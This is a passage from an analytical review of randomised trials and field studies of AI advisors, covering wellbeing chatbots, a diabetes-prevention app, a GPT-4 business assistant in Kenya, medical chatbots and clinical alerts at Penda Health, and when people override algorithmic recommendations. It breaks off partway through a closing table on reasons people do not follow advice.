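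Flourish is built around Sunnie, an avatar coach that ran on GPT-4o or the smaller GPT-4o mini. A typical session starts with a question about the user's mood, followed by a short conversation. Sunnie then recommends an activity, such as writing down three good things, paying someone a compliment or taking a walk in nature. Users collect badges for taking part and receive a weekly summary of their moods.

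After six weeks, students with the app reported more positive feelings than the control group (d = 0.33). Loneliness fell in both groups but faster among students with the app, who also reported a stronger sense of belonging and more resilience. Mindfulness and a broad measure of how well life was going declined in the control group but held steady among students with the app. The app had no detectable effect on negative feelings, depression, anxiety, stress or confidence in academic work.

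These benefits are modest, and some may be smaller than they look. The final gap in positive feelings was 1.09 points, but it grew by an estimated 0.22 points every two weeks, or only about 0.66 in all. Part of the gap may therefore have existed at the start, although the study detected no difference between the groups then. Most of the other positive results only just reached statistical significance, and the study tested about a dozen outcomes. Still, the effects are mostly in the same direction, which would be unusual if they were all due to chance.

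Usage is also uncertain, because students copied the numbers from the app into a survey. Cachia and colleagues give an average of 3.49 days a week, but their figures for each two-week period add up to about 16 days over the six weeks, or about 2.6 days a week. Only 43% of students kept up the recommended two days a week throughout. The final survey was completed by 74% of the treatment group and 70% of the control group, so this trial lost a much larger share of its participants than the UK trial did.

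Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish and sit on its board, and a third advises the company and owns shares in it. Researchers without such ties led recruitment and data collection at the three colleges. The team also registered its hypotheses in advance and published its data. These steps reduce the concern about bias but don't remove it.

### Six months with a therapy-based app

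The strongest results come from a trial in Mexico, reported in *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care* (Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez, 2026). The researchers used Facebook and Instagram advertisements to recruit 1,964 women with at least mild psychological distress, excluding those with high household incomes or postgraduate education. Half received free access to the full version of Mindsurf, a commercial app, for three or six months. The others had to wait six months for access.

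Mindsurf uses cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to question unhelpful thoughts and to return to activities that improve their mood. Its chatbot talks with users and directs them to recorded exercises. The app also has a mood diary and self-assessments.

Over six months, women with access to the app scored 0.29 standard deviations better on a combined measure of depression, anxiety, stress and well-being. With an effect of that size, the average woman with the app would score better than about 61% of women without it. The effect was about 0.30 standard deviations after one and two months and 0.25 after six. In the treatment group, 50% of women had at least moderate depression, compared with 62% in the control group. Severe depression and severe anxiety were also less common with the app, which is some reassurance about safety.

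Women with access to the app also slept about 10 minutes longer a night, exercised slightly more often and missed 0.08 fewer days of work a week, or about two days over six months. They were 35% more likely to have seen a therapist in the past month, though this difference may have arisen partly because some women in the control group put off looking for help while they waited for the app. Angelucci and colleagues estimated that therapy accounted for at most 5% of the improvement in mental health.

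These results came from surprisingly little use of the app. The share of the treatment group who opened it fell from 82% in the first week to 36% by week 8 and about 10% by week 26. Women with six months of access used it for an average of 242 minutes in total, about as long as twelve conversations in the UK trial.

Among participants, 95% answered the survey after one month and 94% after two. After six months, 82% answered, at similar rates in both groups. Replies to weekly text messages about mood also favoured the app, but this evidence is weaker because women who had the app were 9 percentage points less likely to reply.

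The UK adherence figure can't be compared with a control group, because people can't say whether they followed advice they never received. Angelucci and colleagues avoided this problem by asking women in both groups how often they did things the app recommends, such as breathing exercises, writing about their feelings or keeping to a regular bedtime. Women with access to the app did them more often. This is a proper intention-to-treat comparison, although the researchers did not plan the measure in advance and it relies on self-reports.

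Women who knew they had received a free app might also have answered to please the researchers. To test this, the team told a randomly chosen subset what result the researchers hoped to find, and this did not increase the measured effects. The benefits were also no larger among women more inclined to give socially acceptable answers. These checks are better than those in most trials of this kind, but no questionnaire can rule out the problem.

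### Why the results differ

| | UK trial | Flourish | Mindsurf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 2,302 UK adults | 486 US students | 1,964 Mexican women in distress |
| Comparison | Chatbot conversation about hobbies | Waiting list | Waiting list |
| Amount of use | One 20-minute conversation | About 5–20 minutes a week for six weeks | 242 minutes on average with six months of access |
| Answered the final survey | About 95% | 74% with the app, 70% without | 82% |
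| Main result | No difference in well-being (−0.02) | More positive feelings (d = 0.33), no effect on depression or anxiety | Better mental health (0.25 standard deviations at six months) |

The comparison groups probably explain part of the difference. If any friendly, attentive app makes people feel a little better, that improvement will appear as a benefit in a trial that compares the app with a waiting list. It would not produce a difference between the groups in the UK trial, because both talked to GPT-4o. Cachia and colleagues acknowledge that some of their effects may come from general engagement rather than anything specific in the app.

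But this can't easily explain the whole gap. In the UK trial, well-being was back near its starting level at follow-up after either kind of conversation. If both kinds had a lasting benefit, both groups should have ended above that level, unless their well-being would otherwise have fallen that month.

More contact could also matter, and the Mexican trial tested one form of this by extending access after three months for a randomly chosen half of the women who had the app. These women used it for 68 minutes (39%) more than the others but were no better off. Angelucci and colleagues conclude that women had learned useful habits early and no longer needed the app. This seems right for months four to six, when few women were still using it. But the result doesn't show that a single conversation would have been enough, because the trial didn't limit use during the first month, when most of the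 benefit appeared.

In the trial with daily conversations, a chatbot that sought a relationship with the user improved people's mood in the moment by 2.5 percentage points more than one that avoided a relationship. This advantage faded over repeated sessions, and *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* reports no lasting gain in psychological or social health.

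*Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, for a year. Its results are more worrying. Using a chatbot for sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, which the paper links to less contact with other people. This is much weaker evidence than a randomised trial, because users chose how much to talk to the characters, and people who were becoming lonelier may have turned to the chatbot. Also, only 439 of the original 1,182 users completed the second survey.

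The kind of help seems to matter more than the number of sessions. GPT-4o in the UK trial mostly made suggestions and left people to act on them alone, while both apps also guided people through exercises and let them come back on bad days. In Mexico, 37% of sessions began between 9 pm and 6 am, when few therapists are available. Changes in sleep and healthy behaviour could account for 34–48% of the improvement in mental health there. That estimate may be too high, because it comes from a statistical model rather than random assignment, and better mental health also helps people sleep.

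The underlying model is unlikely to be the main reason, because Flourish also ran on GPT-4o or its smaller version. Who took part probably matters a good deal. Every woman in the Mexican trial was in some distress, and those in the worst state at the start gained the most. Students in the Flourish trial did not have to be distressed to join, and the app had no detectable effect on their depression or anxiety. Most people in the UK trial may have had little room to improve on a general measure of well-being.

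Together, the trials give more support to a structured programme for people in distress than to a chatbot that offers good suggestions to anyone who asks. For Ruth, an advisor that guides her through the first week and checks how it went looks more promising than one that only recommends evening walks. But no trial has yet compared those two approaches on the same people, and comparing the apps with waiting lists may have somewhat inflated their measured benefits.

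### Newer models

There is no well-known repeat of the UK trial with a model newer than GPT-4o, so evidence about whether a newer model would do better is indirect.

In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), experts compared advice from language models with the most popular answers on the discussion site Reddit. They ranked the models' advice higher overall and for effectiveness and warmth. *When AI Gives Advice* also reports that GPT-4o beat its successor, GPT-5, on every measure except sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. This suggests that advice does not automatically improve as models become more capable.

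*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) compared several generations of OpenAI's models in emotional conversations. GPT-4o scored highest for the safety of its advice at every stage of a conversation, while empathy scores were about the same for all the models. Every model's score for recognising a crisis was lowest in the "deepening" phase, when the scores also differed most between models.

A newer model could do worse than GPT-4o in a repeat of the UK trial, or it could do better because it remembers more about the user and can follow up over several weeks. Experts can judge whether its suggestions are sensible and kind, but their ratings can't settle which would happen. GPT-4o's suggestions in the UK trial were mostly sensible, and people who received them ended up no happier than people who had talked about their hobbies.

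## Randomised trials that measured health, medical decisions and business results

The trials of emotional support and life advice relied mainly on questionnaires about how people felt. Other researchers have measured outcomes that depend less on a user's mood, such as body weight, blood sugar, small-business income, and whether someone with worrying symptoms chooses the course of action doctors agreed on.

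### An app in place of a human coach

*An AI-Powered Lifestyle Intervention vs Human Coaching in the Diabetes Prevention Program* (Mathioudakis, Lalani and colleagues, 2025) reports a US trial of 368 overweight adults with prediabetes (raised blood sugar), whose median age was 58. The researchers randomly referred half to an automated app called Sweetch and half to remote programmes run by human coaches. The trial ran from October 2021 to December 2024, and each person took part for 12 months.

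The human coaches held 16 weekly sessions, then met people once or twice a month. The app had no coach. It came with a digital scale, tracked weight and activity, and sent prompts to exercise or eat differently. An algorithm chose these prompts by reinforcement learning, a method in which software tries different actions and comes to favour those that earn a reward. In Sweetch, the rewards and penalties depend on what the user does. If Ruth usually went for a walk after a prompt at six in the evening and ignored prompts at noon, the algorithm would send more at six. The algorithm also used data from each user's location, calendar and phone motion sensor.

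To count as a success, a participant had to keep her HbA1c, the usual blood test of average sugar, below the diabetic level of 6.5% throughout. She also had to do at least one of the following:

- lose at least 5% of her weight
- lose at least 4% and be active for at least 150 minutes a week
- lower her HbA1c by at least 0.2 percentage points

Someone who weighed 80 kg could therefore succeed by losing 4 kg, or by lowering her HbA1c from 6.0% to 5.8%.

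Johns Hopkins Medicine's *AI-Powered Diabetes Prevention Program Shows Similar Benefits to Those Led by People* (2025) gives the programme completion rates. A systematic review, *AI-Driven Lifestyle Interventions for Reducing Diabetes Risk*, gives the results for each part of the combined standard.

| | App | Human coaches |
|---|---|---|
| Started the programme | 93.4% | 82.7% |
| Completed the programme | 63.9% | 50.3% |
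| Met the combined standard | 31.7% | 31.9% |
| Lost at least 5% of their weight | 16.9% | 20.0% |
| Lost at least 4% and were active enough | 12.6% | 12.4% |
| Lowered HbA1c by at least 0.2 points (only people who started in the prediabetes range) | 26.9% | 26.9% |

In an intention-to-treat comparison, the success rates were almost the same, even though 117 people completed the app programme and only 93 completed a human-led one. Completing the app programme may have taken less effort than attending sessions for a year, or people who completed a human-led programme may have gained more from it.

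### Equal results, but no group without a programme

Mathioudakis and colleagues designed the trial to test whether the app was "noninferior" to human coaching, meaning not worse by more than a margin they set in advance, which was 15 percentage points. The app's success rate was 0.2 points lower, and the range of uncertainty extended to 8.2 points lower. This was within the margin, so the app met the test for noninferiority.

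A margin of 15 points is generous when only 32% of people succeed with human coaches. An app with a true success rate of 17% would have been within the margin, despite helping only about half as many people. The results were better than the margin required, since they make a rate below about 24% unlikely, but the app could still be somewhat worse than the coaches.

A bigger limitation is that everyone in the trial was offered a programme, so nobody knows how many would have succeeded without one. Johns Hopkins Medicine cites earlier research in which people who completed a human-led programme were 58% less likely to develop diabetes. If the human-led programmes in this trial worked nearly as well, the app probably helped too. But half the people referred to those programmes did not complete them, so the average benefit may have been much smaller.

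Blood sugar can also fall without a programme. The review *Artificial intelligence in prediabetes care* describes a trial that compared Alive-PD, an automated programme, with usual care. After six months, HbA1c had fallen by an average of 0.26 points with the programme and 0.18 points without it, so the fall without the programme was more than two thirds as large. One likely reason is that people enter these trials after a high test result, and an unusually high result tends to be followed by a lower one. Some of the people who lowered their HbA1c by 0.2 points in the Sweetch trial would probably have done so anyway.

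Alive-PD lowered blood sugar more than usual care did, which is some evidence that automated lifestyle advice can lower it. But the difference was only 0.08 points, and Alive-PD was a different product.

The Sweetch trial is most useful to a doctor choosing between the two kinds of referral, or one whose patient can't attend sessions with a coach. It is much weaker evidence that either programme would lower Ruth's blood sugar.

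### People used the app but would often have preferred a coach

*User Engagement and Feature Preferences in an AI-Powered mHealth Intervention* (Lalani, Siew and colleagues, 2026) studied how 151 people in the app group used Sweetch. The median user opened it on 98 of about 330 days, and use declined over the year. Older people used it more than younger people.

People who opened the app on more than 175 days had 2.59 times the odds of meeting the combined standard, compared with people who opened it on 49 days or fewer. If 25% of the light users had succeeded, about 46% of the heavy users would have. The estimate is very uncertain (range 1.11 to 6.01), and Lalani and colleagues warn that heavy use may not have caused the better results. Determined people often follow a programme more closely, and people who lost weight early may have enjoyed opening an app that showed their progress.

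Among the 128 people who answered a survey, 29% agreed that the prompts had helped them reach their goals, and 31% disagreed. More people agreed that the digital scale (50%) and weight tracking (47%) had helped. The prompts were the main use of AI in the app, so much of the app's benefit may have come from the scale and weight tracking rather than from AI. The survey can't show whether it did, because a prompt may get someone to take a walk that she later thinks was her own idea. A trial that gave everyone the scale but only half of them the prompts would be a better test.

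*AI-led Diabetes Prevention Programme Proves Unsatisfying for Patients*, an EMJ report on another follow-up, compares people's opinions of the app and the human coaches. People typically started the app after 11 days, compared with 26 days for human coaching. But the coaches scored higher in every area of a 30-item questionnaire, with the largest gap in overall satisfaction. At the end, 46.5% of the app group said they would have preferred a human coach, while 31.5% of the coached group said they would have preferred the app.

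People were less satisfied with the app than with the coaches but did about as well with it. A company that chose between the two on user ratings would have picked the coaches without learning much about which one improved health. EMJ suggests that the app's lack of conversation may partly explain its low ratings.

### An AI assistant for Kenyan business owners

*The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, *Management Science*) describes a 2023 experiment with 640 small business owners in Kenya, including owners of food stalls, poultry farms and internet cafés. About half, chosen at random, received an assistant that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and answered questions through WhatsApp. The others received a standard business guide, which hardly any of them seem to have used.

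The assistant's instructions were to learn about the business and then offer three to five strategies that would be easy to carry out. Owners could type a number to get more detail on any of them. The researchers warned owners that some advice might be wrong and encouraged them to think carefully about which advice to use.

Owners reported their revenue and profits in four surveys over about two months, and 97% completed all four. Average monthly profit was 25,987 Kenyan shillings (about $160) with the assistant and 25,699 without it. The assistant had no detectable average effect on a score that combined revenue and profit.

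The average hid a difference between weaker and stronger businesses that the researchers had planned in advance to look for. Among owners whose businesses had been doing worse than the median before the experiment, those with the assistant did nearly 10% worse than those without it. Among owners of businesses above the median, those with the assistant may have done over 15% better.

The evidence that the assistant harmed weaker businesses is stronger than the evidence that it helped stronger ones. After a correction for testing several results at once, the loss was still statistically significant, but the gain was not. The average across all the businesses showed no clear gain or loss.

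Owners also reported their own earnings, and those grateful for the free assistant might have exaggerated them. But that would make the assistant look better, so it can't easily explain why weaker businesses reported doing worse.

### Similar advice, different choices

In a February 2024 draft, Otis and colleagues concluded that weaker businesses did worse because their owners had asked for help with harder problems. They dropped this explanation in a later draft, where they reported finding no meaningful difference between the questions from owners of weaker and stronger businesses. A computer model used to predict from the questions which group an owner belonged to was right 49.2% of the time, compared with 51.8% for always guessing the more common group.

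The final paper also attributes the gap to which advice people chose to act on. Owners of weaker businesses had not simply ignored the advice. The median owner sent 9 messages in the weaker group and 8 in the stronger group. Among owners who received answers, the median number of suggestions was 15 in both groups. Words from the assistant's answers also appeared in both groups' descriptions of what they had changed, even after the researchers allowed for the words in the questions.

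Among owners of weaker businesses, 41% of those without the assistant mentioned discounts or advertising when they described recent changes. The assistant raised that share by about 12 percentage points. One owner offered a discount on purchases above 1,000 shillings, and another painted the shop to attract attention.

Owners of stronger businesses more often described changes that suited their circumstances. One rented out gaming accessories in an internet café. Another asked how to keep the power on during blackouts and began using solar energy. A poultry seller bought the chicks the assistant recommended and reported selling chicks for 250 to 300 shillings, up from 150.

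*How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, explains that price cuts and advertising often reduced margins and raised costs without bringing in enough new customers. This is plausible, but it can't be the whole explanation. Among owners without the assistant, those with stronger businesses mentioned discounts or advertising more often (55%) than those with weaker ones (41%). The assistant raised the weaker group's rate to roughly that of the stronger group. The poultry seller also cut some prices slightly. Discounts and advertising can't be bad for every business, so the results must depend partly on who used them and how.

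Profit margins could be one reason. Suppose two shops each sell 100 items a week at 100 shillings. Both cut the price by 10 shillings, and each then sells 130 a week.

| | Shop with a narrow margin | Shop with a wide margin |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of each item | 80 | 50 |
| Weekly profit before the discount | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| Profit on each item after the discount | 10 | 40 |
| Weekly profit after the discount | 1,300 | 5,200 |

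In an invented example, two shops carry out the same advice in the same way, with the same effect on sales, but one loses 35% of its profit while the other's profit rises by 4%. The example shows how advice could harm weaker businesses even if their owners carried it out just as competently.

Other explanations are possible. For example, an owner with little cash may choose generic advice, such as offering a discount, because she cannot afford new stock or solar panels. Because the researchers randomly assigned access to the assistant, the trial is good evidence that access hurt weaker businesses. However, they did not randomise which suggestions owners followed, and the explanation based on choice comes from a later analysis of what owners wrote. The first analysis of this kind led the researchers to a different conclusion.

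The harm here differs from that in Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's model, where Daniel loses out because he follows only half of a plan whose parts depend on each other. A Kenyan shopkeeper who chose one suggestion from a list could carry it out perfectly and still lose money, even though she would have counted as a success on a measure of adherence.

### Ten medical problems, with and without a chatbot

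*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 1,298 UK adults, run between August and October 2024. Participants imagined having a medical problem at home. In one case, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to choose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and name the medical conditions that influenced their choice.

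Three doctors wrote ten such cases and agreed on the right course of action for each. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3, Cohere's Command R+, or whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group searched the internet or relied on what they knew.

The researchers also gave each case directly to the models. The models alone did much better than people who used them.

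| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named one at the end | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chose the right action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

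People with a chatbot chose the right action no more often than the control group and were worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, so if a third of chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group would have done so. All groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

The choice of action matters most for a patient's health, and the models were worse at it than at naming conditions. Alone, they chose the right action only 56% of the time on average. A user who always followed them would still have done better than the participants, who chose correctly 43% of the time overall.

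### Where the right answer got lost

Some users never described the whole problem to the chatbot. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations and found that in 16, the first message described only part of the problem. In 7 of those 16, the user added symptoms later, sometimes because the chatbot asked. Doctors normally ask about other symptoms, because patients often don't know which ones matter.

Participants also often missed relevant conditions that the chatbots mentioned. On average, the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, but participants named one in under 34.5% of cases. A chatbot typically mentioned about two conditions, and 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions that participants listed at the end, 39% were correct, only slightly better than if they had chosen from the chatbot's suggestions at random.

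A rough calculation suggests that more is lost when users fail to recognise the right condition than when the chatbot fails to get the facts it needs. Suppose users name a relevant condition in about half of the conversations where the chatbot mentions one. If the chatbot got all the facts it needed and mentioned a relevant condition 95% of the time, about 48% of users would name one, roughly the same as in the control group, which had no chatbot. If the chatbot got no more information than it does now but users always recognised the right condition when they saw it, the figure would be 69%. Asking better questions would help, but the chatbot would also need to make clear which of its suggestions to take seriously.

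The chatbots were inconsistent too. When two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, a chatbot gave a British user part of a US phone number and the Australian emergency number. Some users noticed mistakes and steered the conversation away from them.

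Participants were paid £2.25 to read about someone else's headache. A real patient would have more reason to be careful and could answer questions that the written case did not cover, but she might also be frightened or in pain. The experiment is therefore poor evidence of how often real patients choose correctly with a chatbot's help, and it did not measure anyone's health. It is, however, good evidence that a model can do well on a medical problem and still fail to help a person solve it. Bean and colleagues point to a similar result among doctors, who did only marginally better on diagnosis problems with a language model than without one, and worse than the model alone.

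Two kinds of test without human participants would have missed the failure. The models usually got passing scores on multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams about the same conditions, and some scored over 80% on topics where fewer than 20% of their users succeeded. The researchers also replaced the human participants with language models that played the patient. These simulated patients chose the right action 57% of the time and named a relevant condition 61% of the time, and their results poorly predicted which cases real people would find difficult.

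The three chatbots are now old. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests, but think it is unclear whether their users will make better decisions. Some improvement seems likely if newer models ask more questions and make fewer mistakes. But the largest loss occurred after the chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition, so more medical knowledge would not have prevented it.

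### Leaving the user to choose from a list

The Kenyan assistant and the medical chatbots both gave people several suggestions and left them to work out which was right. People often ask for advice because they can't judge the options themselves. Someone who can't tell meningitis from a migraine, for example, may not be helped by a list that includes both. Leaving the choice to them still seems respectful, and it fits the view that an advisor should leave the decision to the person being advised.

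Automated advice has done better where the task was narrow and people could quickly measure the result. The review *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* describes a 2023 trial by Nayak and colleagues of 32 adults with type 2 diabetes who needed to start insulin or change their dose. Those using an AI system reached the best dose in 15 days, compared with more than 56 days for those receiving standard care from a clinician. Blood sugar came under control in 81.3% of the AI group and 25.0% of the others. The AI group also followed their treatment better. A gap of 56 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance, but the true difference could be much smaller because the trial was so small.

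The review *Applications of artificial intelligence in personalized nutrition interventions* describes a larger trial, of 225 adults with prediabetes. Some followed a diet based on an algorithm's predictions of how their blood sugar would respond to different meals, and others followed a Mediterranean diet. After six months, HbA1c had fallen by 0.16 points with the personalised diet and 0.08 points with the Mediterranean diet, and the difference persisted at 12 months. The algorithm's predictions may not explain the whole difference, because the personalised programme also included a continuous glucose monitor and feedback from an app. Seeing their blood sugar rise after a meal could have led people to eat differently even without the predictions.

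Someone adjusting her insulin gets a glucose reading within hours and can correct a bad dose. But a Kenyan shopkeeper who cuts her prices and then has a slow week can't tell whether the discount failed or her customers were short of money, so she may keep the discount for months.

Giving people a single recommendation would spare them from choosing from a list, but it would work only if the advisor had enough information to choose for them. The Kenyan assistant often lacked it, because the average question was only about 14 words long, even though the researchers had encouraged owners to describe their businesses in detail. An assistant can't assess a discount, for example, without information about the shop's costs. In an experiment, half of the owners could get the usual list, and the other half could answer questions about their costs, cash and customers before getting one recommended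 change. If weaker businesses did better in the second group, that would be stronger evidence that a better-designed advisor could prevent the harm.

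## Field evidence on people who override or ignore recommendations

Some Kenyan shopkeepers lost money by acting on advice, but people can also lose money, or their health, by ignoring advice that would have helped. To measure the loss, researchers need to know what the advisor recommended, what the person did instead, and how the recommended choice would have turned out. Shops, warehouses and clinics record much of this, but hardly anyone records it about their own life, so most of the evidence comes from people at work.

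### Free investment advice that few people used

One exception is a study of a large German brokerage, which in 2009 began offering free investment advice to about 8,000 randomly chosen customers. Software worked out a better mix of investments for each person, and the brokerage earned no commission on the advice. *Is Unbiased Financial Advice to Retail Investors Sufficient?* (Bhattacharya, Hackethal and colleagues, 2012) recorded what the customers did.

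LeCompte's *Impact of Free, Unbiased Investing Advice*, which summarises an early draft of the study, reports that only 385 of 8,195 customers (about 5%) accepted the offer of free advice. Most of those who accepted followed none of the recommendations. *Good Financial Advice* (2011) adds that more than a third went against the advice, buying securities that were not on the recommended list and selling ones they had been advised to keep.

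Customers would probably have done better by following the advice. LeCompte gives an average return of 24.8% for the recommended portfolios in the months after the offer, compared with 21.2% for the portfolios customers held before it. On €50,000, the difference is €1,800. The recommended portfolios also fluctuated less, with a standard deviation of 9.6% instead of 15.0%. The advice would have cut German shares from 52% of customers' portfolios to 31%. The smaller fluctuations are better evidence for the advice than the higher returns, because a 3.6-point difference over a few months could be luck, while spreading money more widely should reduce fluctuations in most years.

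Most of the possible benefit was lost because people turned down the offer. Even if all 385 people who accepted had followed the advice perfectly and gained 3.6 points, the average gain across everyone offered the advice would have been only 0.17 points (3.6 × 385 ÷ 8,195), or about €85 on €50,000.

The customers who accepted tended to be older, wealthier and more financially sophisticated. Those with the worst past results had more to gain but were less likely to accept. Free advice about education can also go unused. *Promoting Algorithm Adoption in the Presence of Human Experts* (Yang and Wang, 2021) studied a Chinese platform that helped school students apply to college. Few students used its free algorithmic tool, and those who consulted its student volunteers rarely tried the tool.

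It isn't clear why the German customers ignored advice they had agreed to receive. Following it would have meant replacing 75% of the average portfolio, not much more than the 70% they had already been replacing each year, but a long list of trades may still have put them off. LeCompte also notes that the offer came just after investors had lost a lot of money, when they may have trusted brokers less than usual.

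### Treatment for chronic illness

Many patients don't follow medical advice either. In 2003 the World Health Organization put long-term adherence to treatment for chronic illness as low as 50%, a figure that Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite. The WHO defines adherence in terms of "agreed recommendations from a health-care provider", so the patients who don't adhere include many who accepted the advice and then didn't carry it out.

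Newer figures from digital programmes measure something different, but they don't suggest that software has solved the problem. More than a third of people referred to the Sweetch app didn't complete the programme, and few of the Mexican women were still opening Mindsurf after six months.

How much people lose by stopping depends on whether the benefit lasts. The Mexican women kept most of their gains, but someone who stops taking tablets for high blood pressure will usually lose the benefit.

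### When overriding helps

Kesavan and Kushwaha studied a car parts retailer whose merchants could override a data-driven tool (*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, 2020). The merchants did so 71.24% of the time, and their overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%.

The merchants did better than the tool on products in their growth stage, and worse on mature and declining products. They probably did better on growing products because the tool had little sales history for them, while merchants could use other information, such as what local garages were asking for. The retailer would do better to allow overrides for growing products and restrict them for older ones than to ban them all, as a manager who saw only the two figures above might do.

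*Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* reports a similar pattern in forecasts at a large retailer. Managers could improve on the model's forecasts when historical data were limited or conditions were very uncertain, but could make them worse when stakeholders put pressure on them or their incentives conflicted with accuracy.

People sometimes misjudge when they know better than an algorithm. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges who saw an algorithm's recommendation when making bail decisions. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most did no better than if they had overridden it at random.

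At Peru's environmental enforcement agency, by contrast, having an algorithm instead of managers choose analysts' cases reduced the share completed on time by 5 percentage points. Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, randomly gave analysts lists chosen by one or the other. Perhaps the managers knew which analysts were good at which cases.

Being able to override recommendations also protects people from faulty software. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca mention an automatic pricing system that tracked competitors' prices and ended up charging $23 million for a textbook.

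This suggests that Ruth should give her own judgement more weight in the first few weeks, when her advisor has little information about her, and whenever she knows something relevant that it has no record of, such as her bad knee.

### Changing advice that people are likely to refuse

In the warehouses of the Chinese retailer Alibaba, software prescribes which box to use for each order and how to pack it. Workers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, found that some of these workers had a better solution. For example, the software didn't account for items that can be folded or squashed, so workers could sometimes use a smaller box. Others were unable or unwilling to pack the order exactly as prescribed, and often used a larger box.

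Sun and colleagues trained a model to predict when workers would switch to a larger box, then changed the instructions for those packages in advance. In a randomised experiment, the new instructions reduced switching from 29.5% to 23.8% of the targeted packages and cut their average packing time by 4.5%.

The time saved is better evidence of success than the higher adherence, because an advisor can raise adherence by recommending what people would do anyway. For example, Ruth might perfectly follow advice to watch television every evening.

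Adjusting advice in this way can also make it worse in some cases. Under the old instructions, about 70% of the targeted packages did not end up in a larger box. If the new algorithm prescribed larger boxes for all the targeted packages, some boxes would be bigger than necessary. Similarly, an advisor that recommends a 15-minute walk because most people would refuse an hour will give worse advice to those who would have walked the hour.

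### Red alerts in Nairobi clinics

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, used a GPT-4o-based tool called AI Consult to check clinicians' notes during each visit. It showed a green tick if it found no problem, a yellow bell for a moderate concern and a red pop-up for a serious one. Clinicians had to acknowledge a red alert before continuing, but they could leave their decision unchanged. Penda counted a visit as "left in red" if at least one part, such as the diagnosis or the treatment, was still red at the last check.

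*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits between January and April 2025. Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. For the other half, it ran in the background without showing alerts, so the researchers could see how often those clinicians' visits would have ended with a red alert.

At first, both groups left 35–40% of visits in red, so the alerts were making little difference. This was partly because the software was slow and some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicine. Penda sped up the software and coached clinicians to write their notes during the visit. Respected colleagues explained the tool's strengths and limits, and Penda told clinicians how often they left visits in red and how they compared with their peers.

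Independent doctors then rated the notes from a sample of visits, without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

| | First month | After active help began |
|---|---|---|
| Visits left in red, with the tool | 35–40% at the start | Fell to 20% |
| Visits left in red, without the tool | 35–40% at the start | About 40% |
| Reduction in treatment errors | 4.3% | 12.7% |
| Reduction in diagnostic errors | 6.4% | 16.0% |
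| Reduction in errors in taking a history | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Reduction in errors in ordering tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |

Clinicians seem to have acted on more alerts after Penda introduced the coaching, the peer comparisons and the faster software, and most kinds of error fell further. But Penda introduced all three at around the same time and did not randomise them, so we can't tell which mattered most. Clinicians also had more practice by then. The uncertainty ranges for the two treatment figures overlap. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

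Fewer errors in the notes did not lead to a detectable improvement in patients' health. Eight days after their visit, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, and only about 39% of patients answered the follow-up call.

A later trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), was better designed to detect effects on patients. It tested an almost identical tool in Penda's clinics, with 9,691 patients and no added incentives for clinicians to use it. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of other patients. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate favoured the tool, but the tool may have had no effect.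 They estimate that the true result lies between 13 fewer failures and 1 more per 1,000 patients.

An expert panel in that trial reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed 19.5% of the 1,000 fully, 57.3% partly and 23.2% not at all. The panel considered the clinician's decision justified in 284 cases. Clinicians followed 805 alerts partly or not at all, so the panel considered at most 35% of those decisions justified.

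Following every alert would not be safe either. *Safety of a large language model based clinical decision support* (2026), a study of African primary care, found actively harmful recommendations in 115 encounters, or 7.8%. Clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62% of all encounters, but they were not selective enough to keep out most of the harmful advice, and 67 of the harmful recommendations appeared in the final notes.

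Penda shouldn't aim to have no visits left in red, because reviewing doctors found no meaningful treatment error in about a third of the visits left in red over treatment. The alerts were still informative. Korom and colleagues report that the doctors found a treatment error in 68% of visits where the final treatment check was red, compared with 34% where it was green.

### Five reasons for not following advice

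A log that says only "did not walk" could have several explanations, and they call for different responses.

| Reason | Ruth's case | Remedy | Should the advisor respect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private knowledge | Her knee hurts | Ask why, then change the advice | Yes |
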